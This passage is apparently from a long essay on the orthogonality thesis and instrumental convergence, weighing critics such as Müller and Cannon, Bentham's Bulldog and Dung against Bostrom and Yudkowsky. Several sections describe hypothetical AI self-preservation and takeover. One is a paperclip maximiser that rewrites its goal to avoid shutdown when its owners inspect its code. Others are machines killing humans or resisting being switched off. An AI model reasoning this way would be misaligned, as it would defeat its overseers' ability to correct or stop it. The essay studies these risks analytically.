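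Müller and Cannon add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence does not save the argument. The orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part, while the machine in the first premise has the other parts too. To repair it, someone has to find one kind of intelligence that makes both premises true.

If intelligence means general intelligence, the second premise seems false, because people weigh their goals against one another and sometimes give one up on ethical grounds. Someone whose parents raised them to count grains of sand could decide that this was a waste of a life. An intellect that far exceeds ours should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon think anyone who denies this needs substantial new arguments. If intelligence means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful, because AlphaZero is already superhuman in this sense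 and threatens nobody.

### Stepping outside the game

According to Müller and Cannon, AlphaZero cannot move between frames. A frame is what a reasoner treats as relevant to a problem. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A chess program cannot do this because its frame is always the board.

Müller and Cannon use this to criticise a later version of Omohundro's story about a chess machine. In it, a computer with the goal of maximising its chess performance works out that it needs electricity and computing power, and that killing all humans might be the safest way to secure them. The computer becomes dangerous by reasoning about the world beyond the board, which AlphaZero never does. Müller and Cannon ask why a computer that can realise that power stations are relevant to its chess would not also realise that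 it should reflect on its goal.

One answer is that a machine would escape control by breaking into computers, persuading people and designing better machines, which are all means to a goal. These methods require very broad knowledge of the world, but a system could have that knowledge and still rank its options by a single criterion.

Müller and Cannon's own comparison fits this answer better than they intend. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes. The general may even decide to lose a battle, but she does so to win the war, and in their example she never asks whether the war is worth fighting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a similar case, a tourist who meets heavy traffic while driving to the airport, turns round and rebooks for the next day, changing one goal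 to protect a higher one.

Müller and Cannon's argument needs a further step, from revising lower goals to revising the highest. People may well revise their highest goals, but widening the frame does not by itself require this.

### Fourteen thoughts about a game of Go

To show how arbitrary the dividing line is, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved AlphaGo with superhuman instrumental intelligence. They list fourteen thoughts. On their reading, the argument for catastrophe assumes that the machine can have four of them:

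- It could win by bribing its opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances of getting what it wants.
- Killing all humans would make it more likely to win, so it should do that.

The argument also assumes that the machine cannot have the other ten:

- Winning by playing better is more honourable than winning by bribery.
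- It is responsible for what it does.
- Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate their rights.
- Killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal.
- It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing a person hurts them, which is a reason to avoid it.
- Some things matter more than its winning at Go.
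- It is better for goals to be consistent.
- Some goals are better than others.
- The greatest overall utility is better than the least.

Müller and Cannon doubt that any intelligence would include the four thoughts in the first group but exclude the ten in the second. They are right that this division is strange. A machine that planned to take over the world would have to foresee that people would suffer and resist. To use threats, it would need to know that stabbing hurts. It would also have a practical reason to prefer consistent goals, since an agent with circular preferences can lose money on every round of trades. A machine that could have none of the ten thoughts would therefore be bad at acting on the other four.

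The physicist David Deutsch makes the broader argument, in his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), that a program that cannot choose its own aims is not general at all. He holds that thinking means inventing explanations and criticising them, and that nobody can specify in advance which ideas a thinker will need. A chess program has to improve by the standard its programmers gave it, while a general intelligence might get better at chess because it enjoyed the game, or might refuse to play. On this view, a fixed goal rules out some thoughts, so a mind with one could not be fully creative.

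Deutsch's argument is partly about the word "general", and what people call a machine does not affect its abilities. But Deutsch also implies that a machine with a fixed goal would be less inventive, which would make the strong form of the orthogonality thesis false. To show this, he would need to explain why the highest goal has to be open to revision. A paperclip maximiser could change its mind about which problems are interesting, what counts as a good explanation and how to do research, while keeping only its highest goal fixed.

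### Considering a thought and being moved by it

Both arguments depend on the assumption that a machine with a fixed goal cannot have certain thoughts. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have and does not limit what the agent can think about, though Müller and Cannon say that it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. AlphaGo+++ could have all fourteen thoughts and act only on those that affected its chances of winning. Like the cube maker with correct views about ethics, it might agree that stabbing someone was wrong and still choose its actions by whether they helped it win.

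Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that an agent could have moral insight without moral motivation. They question whether this is possible, and say that anyone who adds it as a premise no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But the premise adds less than they suggest, because the orthogonality thesis is about goals and already leaves open what an agent believes. Their doubt that moral insight can fail to motivate is more serious, and it depends on what moral knowledge is.

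Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered the list with a thought experiment. Suppose you learn, with complete certainty, that someone has kidnapped every human and locked them in secret prisons. You are in a lifelike simulation, and the people around you are characters with no feelings. Somewhere in the simulation is a Go board, and everyone goes free if white wins the game, but if black wins, everyone, including your children, faces torture forever.

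You would still have all your general intelligence, and you would now accept the first four thoughts on the list. You would bribe the character playing black, make sure nobody switched you off, gather power, and get rid of any character who might help black. You would be indifferent to most of the other ten. You would care about looking honourable only as long as you needed the characters' help. If someone told you that some things matter more than winning at Go, you would ask what could possibly matter more than this game.

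The example shows how a person could reason about almost nothing except winning at Go without being stupid or unreflective. But this person wants to win only to save people, and would stop playing if the kidnappers turned out to be lying. So the example shows that a general reasoner can pursue a strange goal single-mindedly but, like the argument from payment, it doesn't show that one could have that goal as its final goal.

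Byrnes's readers have human desires, so his story about prisons had to give them a human motive for caring about Go. A machine would not need that story. It could be as indifferent to people as players of the video game Breakout are to the coloured blocks they destroy.

He also pointed out that reflection might come too late. Even if careful thought would end a machine's indifference to suffering, the machine might be too busy to think about it. It could destroy all life, spend 30 million years proving theorems about Go, and only then conclude that Go didn't matter. Müller and Cannon's argument is reassuring only if the machine reflects early enough and reaches a conclusion that is good for us.

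### What human beings show

Humans are the only general reasoners whose reflection on goals we know much about, and they pursue very different goals. The mathematician Andrew Wiles spent years trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Buddhist monks devote their lives to reaching nirvana. Hitler pursued the extermination of the Jews until his death. All of them could reason about many subjects, including what they were doing and why. The ability to question goals therefore does not guarantee that people will end up with the same goals, or with harmless ones.

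Müller and Cannon can accept all this, since they claim only that a general intelligence would be able to revise its goals. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals* offers evidence for that claim. Soldiers die for their country and revolutionaries for a future they have only imagined, although evolution gave both a fear of death. The post also suggests that a sceptic could reply that intelligence may let people take pleasure in the thought of dying for a good reason, which would be a new way of pursuing an old goal.

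A sceptic can explain many changes of heart as changes only in instrumental goals. Someone who stops wanting chocolate after reading about the calories may have wanted it only because it was enjoyable, and now puts their health first. A child whose parents made him produce paperclips may have done it to please them, and stopped once he left home.

These explanations are often plausible. But if every change of goal counts as a change of means, no human behaviour could be evidence against the view that final goals stay the same. People have no written list of final goals to check, so their behaviour leaves the question open. The question would be easier to answer for a machine whose programmers had written its final goal into the code.

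### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting an intelligent agent to keep its final goal is an argument about what the agent would choose if it could change it. He uses the example of Mohandas Gandhi, who led India's non-violent campaign for independence. Arbital gives the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people, and he knows what it does.
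2. He predicts that if he takes it, he will want to murder people and will then do so.
3. He judges this future by the values he has now, and he now thinks murder is terrible.
4. He refuses the pill.

For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a change that made it care about the welfare of all sentient beings instead.

Gandhi can study the pill for years, listen to every argument for taking it, and still refuse. A chess engine keeps its objective because it cannot consider another one, but an agent like Gandhi would keep its goal even after considering the alternative. The ability to reflect on a goal therefore might not make an agent more likely to give it up. It could even help the agent protect the goal, because an agent that understands itself can notice when something is about to change its goal.

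Bostrom argues that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and preserving their final goals. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

The Gandhi example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because most readers agree with him about murder. They may feel that he refuses the pill because killing is wrong, a reason that a paperclip maximiser would not have. Someone who cares only about his own pleasure is a better test. He would have a selfish reason to refuse a pill that he knew would make him give his money away.

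Gandhi's reasoning also fails for some of the things people want, because it applies only to the values by which an agent judges its options. A smoker may gladly take a pill that removes his craving for cigarettes, even though he will then smoke less. He judges his future by his health and comfort, and the craving interferes with both.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that a rational agent has no obligation to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent does not, by abandoning a goal, fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

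One of their examples is about a woman called Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She didn't fail at her goal on either day, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Keeping a goal can therefore be rational. Southan denies only that giving it up would be irrational.

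A critic in the same discussion replies with a simplified version of another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She knows this and does not press it. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she must press the button to get one. The critic holds that this is so even though she will no longer care when the wall stays unfinished.

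Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need later, for example by burning your passport the night before a flight. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time Marian fails to achieve her goal, she no longer has it.

The critic has the stronger argument. The traveller is irrational as soon as she burns the passport, before she has missed any flight, and Marian is likewise irrational as soon as she leaves the button alone. The proposed exception explains why Marian won't be failing on the second day, but it doesn't address the mistake she made on the first.

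A common view about means and ends could give Southan and colleagues some support. Suppose someone intends to run a marathon but never trains. Many philosophers think she can become consistent either by training or by giving up the marathon. On this view, Marian could rationally decide that she no longer wants a blue wall. But the view doesn't excuse her if she still wants one and lets the desire lapse.

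The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, though Andreou (2023) raises doubts about this view. Supèr (2023), in *Instrumental rationality in temporally and collectively extended action*, illustrates it with a person who enjoys treats. Each treat makes almost no difference to her health, so she may be rational every time she eats one, yet she is irrational over the years as her health declines. If Tenenbaum is right, it isn't enough for Southan and colleagues to show that Marian was never irrational at any one moment. The cases differ, though, because the person eating treats never stops wanting to be healthy, while Marian stops wanting a blue wall.

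### How a machine scores its future

Whether abandoning a goal is irrational is a separate question from whether a machine would do it. A paperclip maximiser's actions depend on how it scores its options, and it can score them without a theory of rationality.

Commenters in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* compare several possible machines. One scores the whole future by the goal it has now. Another scores each day by the goal it will have that day. Suppose both currently have the goal of making paperclips and are choosing tonight which goal to have tomorrow.

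| Choice tonight | Result tomorrow | Score by tonight's goal | Score by tomorrow's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 10 paperclips | 10 | 10 |
| Switch to wanting cakes | 10 cakes | 0 | 10 |
| Switch to a goal that gives 1,000 points for doing nothing | Nothing | 0 | 1,000 |

A machine that judges the three choices by the goal it has tonight keeps wanting paperclips, while one that judges them by the goal it will have tomorrow switches to the easiest goal available and stops working. A machine that ignored tomorrow altogether would have no preference among the choices, but it would also be unable to plan ahead.

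In 2016 work that the commenters discuss, Tom Everitt and colleagues similarly concluded that an idealised agent resists a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal. A chess engine already evaluates the future this way within a game, since it scores positions twenty moves ahead by its current objective.

One commenter expects developers to build capable AI systems that judge the future by their current goals, because people roughly do so themselves and nobody has a good plan for making a very useful AI that does not. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it depends on assumptions about which machines people will build, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion about almost any superintelligence, however alien. Developers may therefore build machines that protect their goals even if Southan and colleagues are right about rationality. If their critics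 are right, goal preservation still applies only to agents that care about the future and judge it by their present goals.

### When an agent would change its goal

An agent that follows Gandhi's reasoning will sometimes choose to change its goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that goal preservation has exceptions, especially where other agents respond to an agent's goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's owners are about to inspect its code and will probably shut it down if they find it cares only about paperclips. It could rewrite itself to care equally about paperclips and staples, which the owners would prefer.

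| Choice | Chance of staying on | Paperclips if it stays on | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 5% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Add staples to the goal | 90% | 500,000 | 450,000 |

The maximiser should add staples to its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. This would be a real change of goal, since the machine would no longer choose its actions by counting paperclips alone. But it would have made the change without evaluating whether paperclips were worth making.

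Developers might also try to remove the incentive to protect a goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies how to construct corrigible goals, which leave an agent willing to accept changes from its developers. An agent that welcomed every change could rewrite its goal without permission, so the paper also defines a test for an incentive to do that. The test caps the score for changing the goal at the score for keeping it. If the cap alters the agent's best choices, the goal gave the agent an incentive to change it. In the example with staples, the cap lowers the score for changing the goal from 450,000 to 50,000. Changing the goal is then no better than keeping it, so the original goal did give the machine an incentive to change it.

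Agents with several goals are harder to predict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that continuing to exist may be useful for one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The same is true of keeping a particular goal. An agent that wanted both paperclips and peace, but cared more about peace, might remove its desire for paperclips if that desire kept causing fights.

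The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has examined how far instrumental convergence holds when an agent's desires are chosen at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found only biases towards particular choices, including one towards preserving desires. Goal preservation is therefore better understood as a tendency than as a guarantee.

Another philosopher, Wolfhart Totschnig, argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a general AI could become autonomous in the philosophers' sense, meaning that it could decide its own principles of action. Engineers use the word for a machine that can operate without human guidance. The usual reply, as in the Gandhi argument, is that changing a final goal would work against that goal. Totschnig thinks this reply wrongly treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. In his view, the goal may change as that understanding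 develops.

Someone whose highest aim is to please the gods might come to believe that there are none. Gandhi could compare his two futures by the number of murders in each, but this person cannot compare futures by how much they please the gods, because he thinks there are no gods to please. He has to find another aim or reinterpret the old one, and he cannot use the old aim to decide how.

A goal like making paperclips is less likely to collapse in this way, since paperclips do exist. But a maximiser would still have to decide whether a clip made of a few dozen atoms counts as a paperclip, and its original concept might not settle the question. Totschnig's argument gives a reason to expect some goals to change as a machine learns more, but not to expect them to become kinder. If the maximiser decided that the tiny clips counted, it would have revised its goal but would still want to turn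 everything into paperclips.

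## The view that a superintelligence would find out what is good and do it

Gandhi refuses the pill because he judges his future by the values he already has. A machine that judged its future the same way would keep even a very odd goal, unless something it learned could change what it cared about. Some people think moral knowledge would do that. If some things really are worth pursuing and paperclips are not, a machine that fills the world with paperclips is making the same kind of mistake as the man who spends forty years collecting bottle caps. A mind much cleverer than ours might notice the mistake and stop.

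The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. A rational mind that knows them acts on them.

If all three are true, and a superintelligence would be rational, it would do what is good whatever goal it started with. Nobody could then build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, unless making paperclips were good. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls the hoped-for result "natural alignment", because the machine would come to share our values by discovering the same ones.

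### The case for doubting orthogonality

Bentham's Bulldog (2023) makes this argument most directly, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. The pseudonymous blogger puts the chance that the thesis is true at about 50% and objects mainly to people who treat it as certain. The post starts with Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, the blogger argues, he would see that the day of the week does not affect how bad a pain is. Likewise, the blogger argues, a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

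The blogger argues that a machine could pick up moral truths while learning engineering, odd as that may seem. Evolution, the blogger says, built humans to reproduce, but the general reasoning it gave them also let them work out that some of their desires made no sense. A machine able to take over the world would certainly know calculus and that there can be no married bachelors, and it could not learn these truths by observation. If it can find them by reasoning, the blogger sees no reason to think moral truths would be out of its reach.

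The blogger thinks that our being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser easily shows very little. We can also imagine someone who reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which they reject, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. The post quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that the maximiser in these stories has mastered moral philosophy so that it can deceive people better, but never uses it to question its own instructions. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is "trivial".

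Bostrom would reply that a strong enough standing desire could override any moral beliefs the machine formed. The blogger answers that developers can't write desires directly into a modern AI. They have to train it, just as the best chess programs learn by playing many games instead of following hand-written rules. And if developers did learn to program values directly, they could program good ones. The blogger also argues that reflection can overcome a built-in desire. People have reasoned their way out of some instinctive disgust, and a machine that experienced pleasure would realise that pleasure was better than paperclips.

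The remark about chess does not help the argument much, because AlphaZero learned its strategies by playing, but its programmers supplied the objective, and playing did not change it. The blogger is right that nobody can directly program a lasting desire for paperclips into a neural network. But if developers have only loose control over what training produces, they may end up with a system that has strong desires nobody chose. The answer about reflection assumes the third premise, that seeing something is good makes a mind want it.

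### Hume and Kant

This dispute stems from an older one between Hume and Immanuel Kant about whether reason can help determine what we should value. The philosopher David Chalmers brought it into the discussion of advanced AI in 2010. On Hume's view, a system could have any values at all, however intelligent and rational it was. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and rationality rises with intelligence, machines that kept designing smarter machines would also be designing more moral ones.

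Chalmers saw two ways that greater intelligence might fail to make a machine moral. Intelligence might increase without rationality, or Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, which ordinary intelligence would not bring. Chalmers also noted that if Kant was right, a machine might reject the values its makers gave it as irrational, which would make the values of later machines harder to control. He leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain.

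A chess engine has a Humean design, which keeps its knowledge of the game separate from its scoring of results. Chalmers accepted that such designs are possible, at least in limited systems. He did not think it obvious that every AI would have this design, that human minds have it, or that it is a good way to build a general intelligence.

### Moral truths need not affect anyone

Moral realism, the first premise, is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards the opposite view. Bentham's Bulldog gives realism an 85% chance of being true.

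The 2023 post raises that figure from 85% to 92.5% with a wager. If realism is false, nothing matters, so people lose nothing by acting as if it were true. The blogger gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being sound, which leaves only 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% for the case where realism is false and the wager fails too. But a wager can only give people a reason to act as though realism were true. It doesn't make realism more likely or affect what a machine will do, so the figure should stay at 85%. If this argument is the main reason to doubt orthogonality, a 50% chance that orthogonality is false requires the other two premises to have a joint probability of about 0.50 / 0.85 ≈ 59%. Most of the doubt in the argument is therefore about those two premises.

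Moral realism alone does not contradict the orthogonality thesis. There is a true number of grains of sand on Boracay, and most people will never look for it or care what it is. Moral truths might be just as easy to ignore. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* separates the existence of moral truths from the prediction that people will agree about them. A realist and an anti-realist can both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals are really true. Another realist might expect no agreement and still hold that one set of values is correct.

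Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that readers who find moral realism confused could instead ask whether beings with very different starting points, including aliens and AIs, would come to share ethical views under the right conditions.

### Would a superintelligence discover them?

In a later piece, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The argument requires the stronger claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind would find those answers, including minds whose builders never thought about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog is undecided about that claim.

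One reason to doubt this view is that reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more consistent. If one person starts out convinced that all suffering matters equally, and another that their own family's suffering matters more, each could spend a thousand years removing contradictions from their views and they might still disagree. A commenter on the 2023 post compared this with geometry. Euclid's assumption about parallel lines seemed undeniable for centuries, until mathematicians found equally consistent geometries without it.

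The blogger replies to this kind of worry that humans seem to know things they could not have learned from consistency alone. For example, we know that the universe is billions of years old and was not created five minutes ago with fake fossils and false memories, although both stories are consistent. A machine might be able to know such things in the same way we do. That is a reasonable hope, but our knowledge may depend on our starting assumptions, and a machine might have different ones.

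Bostrom also suggests that an agent could be very good at choosing means to its ends but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths, even if every fully rational agent would grasp them and be motivated by them. Similarly, a chemist can be excellent at chemistry despite being colour-blind. An AI that had never felt pain might not understand what is bad about it, though the blogger thinks it could learn this from human writing, or that people could build conscious machines for this purpose.

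In the comments on the 2023 post, the blogger argues that anything good at reasoning in general will also be good at chess, unless someone deliberately prevents it, and that the same should be true of ethics. This is a fair reason to expect a superintelligence to be good at ethics. But a brilliant mathematician who could become a strong chess player may not want to play. If ethics resembles chess in this way, a superintelligence would reason well about ethics when that was useful to it, such as for predicting what people will object to, and could otherwise ignore it.

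A critic in the same discussion imagined a machine whose builders design it to discover which moral rules are true but forget to make it follow them. The machine would know the true rules and go on breaking them. The critic concluded that saying moral truths can motivate adds a premise to saying they are true. The blogger agreed and said the post had also argued for that premise.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

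That argument relies on Parfit's example. Parfit specified that the man has no false beliefs. He knows that an operation next Tuesday will hurt far more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

The man could have true beliefs and choose good means to his ends. If he is still irrational, as Parfit thought, then rationality requires more than that, and it is no longer obvious that a superintelligence would be rational in Parfit's sense.

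| Meaning of "rational" | Would a superintelligence be rational? | Would a rational mind care about future Tuesdays? |
|---|---|---|
| Good at predicting and at choosing means | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Also cares about what is worth caring about | This is the question in dispute | Yes, if Parfit is right |

The blogger's argument needs two answers, and neither row has both. Müller and Cannon accused their opponents of changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through an argument, and the meaning of "rational" can change in the same way here.

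The example may also persuade people for a reason unrelated to moral truth. On Wednesday morning, with a mildly painful operation due that day, the man would pay a dollar to swap it for an agonising one the following Tuesday. When Tuesday arrived, he would pay again to swap it for a mild one on Wednesday. He could go on like this every week, losing money and never having the operation. He could avoid this by planning ahead, but the problem arises because his preferences change with the calendar. A paperclip maximiser has the same goal every day, so nobody could exploit it in this way. We might find the man's attitude absurd because his preferences on different days conflict, and then wrongly assume that a love of paperclips has the same defect.

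### Can someone know what is right and not care?

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motive to do it. On this view, someone who says that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal doesn't really mean it. Externalists think that a person can sincerely judge an act right and still have no motive to do it.

The argument seems to need internalism. According to Dung, the mathematician Olle Häggström holds that a superintelligence would have to be moral if there are moral truths, they are knowable, and internalism is correct. In the 2020 survey, about 41% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would lean towards both (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower, since realists are, in Dung's view, clearly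 more likely than others to be externalists.

Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or rational in practical matters, and a superintelligence might be neither. Even if its moral judgements gave it some motive to do good, a stronger desire to make paperclips could override it.

Natural alignment, which Sekatskaya thinks is possible, also needs favourable conditions. She thinks it would fail if developers forced values on a machine, because an autonomous agent won't willingly keep norms that people use to suppress its autonomy. If knowing the moral truth were enough to make any mind act on it, the developers' behaviour would make no difference.

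Dung sets these weaknesses aside and grants the strong version of internalism, which says that a sincere moral judgement always motivates whoever makes it. He argues that even this would not make a superintelligence moral, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how learning about morality will affect someone.

His example is the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well and doesn't care about it. A professor of ethics, for instance, might write excellent papers and give sound advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say he is not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he is using words like "ought" to report what other people think. So if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will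 say that it was not making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

He is right about this. A bachelor is unmarried by definition, but he can still marry and stop being a bachelor. Similarly, if moral judgements motivate by definition, a machine can lack the motive by not making moral judgements in that sense, even if it knows everything the professor knows. Häggström's argument would need a separate reason to think that high intelligence always brings the kind of understanding that motivates. According to Dung, what internalists say the amoralist lacks has nothing to do with intelligence.

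Bentham's Bulldog discusses the similar case of clever psychopaths. The blogger replies that most people are weak-willed and that the argument for caring about others is hard to follow, whereas a fully rational AI would understand and act on it. The blogger also points out that no clever person is indifferent to their own suffering. But humans share a nervous system that makes pain hard to ignore, so this is weak evidence about a machine that might have nothing similar.

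### Yudkowsky's options for the internalist

In Arbital, Yudkowsky calls the strongest position in this area "universalist moral internalism". It holds that what is right must, by definition, motivate any being that understands it, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that most modern internalists mean something milder, that a speaker who calls an act right is partly claiming that the act motivates them. A paperclip maximiser is compatible with the milder view because it need not call anything right.

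He lists what someone with the stronger view could say about a paperclip maximiser that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures that surround a star and capture its energy:

- There is a hidden flaw in the reasoning that says such a machine is possible.
- The machine is not truly intelligent, whatever it can build.
- It does not truly understand what is right, even if it predicts everything people will say on the subject.
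- Its mind is defective in a way that would make it less capable in practice.
- There are no moral truths, because a true moral argument would have to persuade everyone and none persuades the maximiser.
- Moral truths don't motivate every mind after all.

Denying that the machine is intelligent, or that it understands, changes only what we call it, because it would still build the Dyson spheres. Giving up on moral truths is an overreaction. Yudkowsky adds that it also undermines itself, because the maximiser doesn't care whether its own goal persuades everyone. An internalist who wants to predict that the machine will not exist, or will not be so capable, has to find the hidden flaw or identify the defect that would make it worse at engineering or planning. Such a defect would refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, but nobody has yet shown what it would be.

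A realist loses nothing by choosing the last option, since a machine that never considers what is right is no evidence against moral truths.

If internalism is true, a machine could have a reason to avoid learning about morality. Forethought suggests that if moral beliefs are motivating, people may prefer to avoid those that would work against their interests, which may be why some of us dislike being lectured about giving to charity. For a paperclip maximiser, moral knowledge would be like Gandhi's pill. If it suspected that studying ethics would make it care about people, it might study only as much as it needed to predict what humans would do. But if moral knowledge is hard to separate from the knowledge needed for prediction, the machine might not stop in time.

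### Whether the truth would be good for us

A superintelligence's discovery of morality might not be good news for humans, although people who hope for it usually expect it to be. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog suggests that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that this knowledge might transform the desires of every rational agent. That purpose might have little to do with human welfare. Forethought likewise thinks that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange.

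Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if it were objectively good for a machine to kill us, it should do so, and we would be wrong to resist. Dung says much the same in a footnote. This may be a consistent ethical position, but it means that humanity could die out even if all three premises were true. To show that people would be safe, the argument needs a fourth premise, that keeping them alive is objectively better.

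### What would count as evidence

Chess engines provide almost no evidence in this dispute. An engine has no access to moral truths, if there are any, so they would not affect its behavior whether or not they motivate the minds that know them. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it. Stockfish would certainly behave as it does whether the claim is true or false, so after observing Stockfish, or any number of engines like it, the probability is still (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

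Lu (2026) suggests in *Meta-ethics and AI* that for us to credit a machine with an ethics of its own, it would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found that they conflicted. Lu compares this with how people spoke about game programs. They attributed Deep Blue's success to brute calculation and rules supplied by humans, but many credited AlphaGo with insight into Go when it found moves that professionals went on to study. Lu thinks it might similarly be reasonable to say that a machine had its own ethics if it came up with new moral principles and people learned from them.

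AlphaGo is better evidence that a superintelligence could discover what is good than that it would act on the discovery. AlphaGo found new ways to win at Go, but it did not come up with a better aim than winning. A machine could be just as original about ethics and have no motive to act on its conclusions. To learn whether moral knowledge motivates a machine, we would have to see what it does when its moral conclusions conflict with its goal.

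| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A chess engine ignores ethics | Nothing either way |
| A chatbot trained on human opinions gives good moral advice | Machines can learn what people think is right |
| AIs built in very different ways reach the same moral conclusion, one that their training did not favour | Intelligent minds tend to discover the same answers |
| An AI gives up part of its goal to act on such a conclusion, with no reward for doing so | Moral knowledge can motivate a machine |
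| An AI understands ethics better than any human and pursues an unrelated goal with undiminished skill | Moral knowledge does not motivate every mind |

Agreement among AIs about ethics would be strong evidence only if they had reached their conclusions independently. Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several superintelligences to reason by different methods, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those about ethics. If very different methods gave the same moral answers, Bentham's Bulldog would take that as evidence that they were tracking the truth. But today's language models may agree only because they all learn from much the same human writing.

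Good behaviour is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Developers reward chatbots for being considerate, so a considerate chatbot may be doing what its training reinforced. A better test would start with AIs trained towards several unrelated goals, such as making paperclips or counting grains of sand, and never rewarded for acting morally. If they all became kinder as they came to understand ethics, even though this set back their original goals, that would be strong evidence for the third premise.

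Before running such a test, the two sides would have to agree on how to measure moral understanding without looking at what the AI does with it. Otherwise, an internalist could explain away every intelligent machine that acted callously by saying that it had not really understood. The two sides might ask the AI to predict which conclusions thoughtful people will reach about cases nobody has yet discussed.

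## The view that goals and intelligence develop together

Anyone who thinks that moral knowledge motivates every mind has to say that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could never exist. Other critics of the orthogonality thesis accept that one could exist, but deny that this tells us much about the minds people will build. They think that a mind's goals change as it becomes more intelligent, and that some goals are more likely than others to survive these changes.

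### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom claimed only that almost any combination of intelligence and goals could exist. But he called the two "orthogonal," which in statistics often means uncorrelated, so some readers may conclude that we can't infer anything about a mind's goals from its intelligence.

The difference matters to anyone estimating the danger from AI. Suppose a superintelligence could have any of 10,000 final goals, and humanity would survive only ten of them. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of survival is 0.1%. If developers aim for one of the ten and succeed half the time, it is about 50%. All 10,000 goals are possible in both cases, so the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to prefer one estimate over the other. A sceptic who commented on Arbital's article complained that people defend a true but useless version of the thesis, then rely on a useful but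 implausible one.

Goals and intelligence could be linked in practice even if no law of nature linked them. Nearly all developers would prefer not to destroy the world and will choose goals accordingly. The easiest route to general intelligence might be to copy a human brain in software, and the copy would start out with human motives. Or a machine might have to acquire some social feelings to predict how people treat each other. These are only conjectures, but Armstrong's list of what a critic must believe does not count against them, because he was arguing with people who think some goals are impossible, not just rare.

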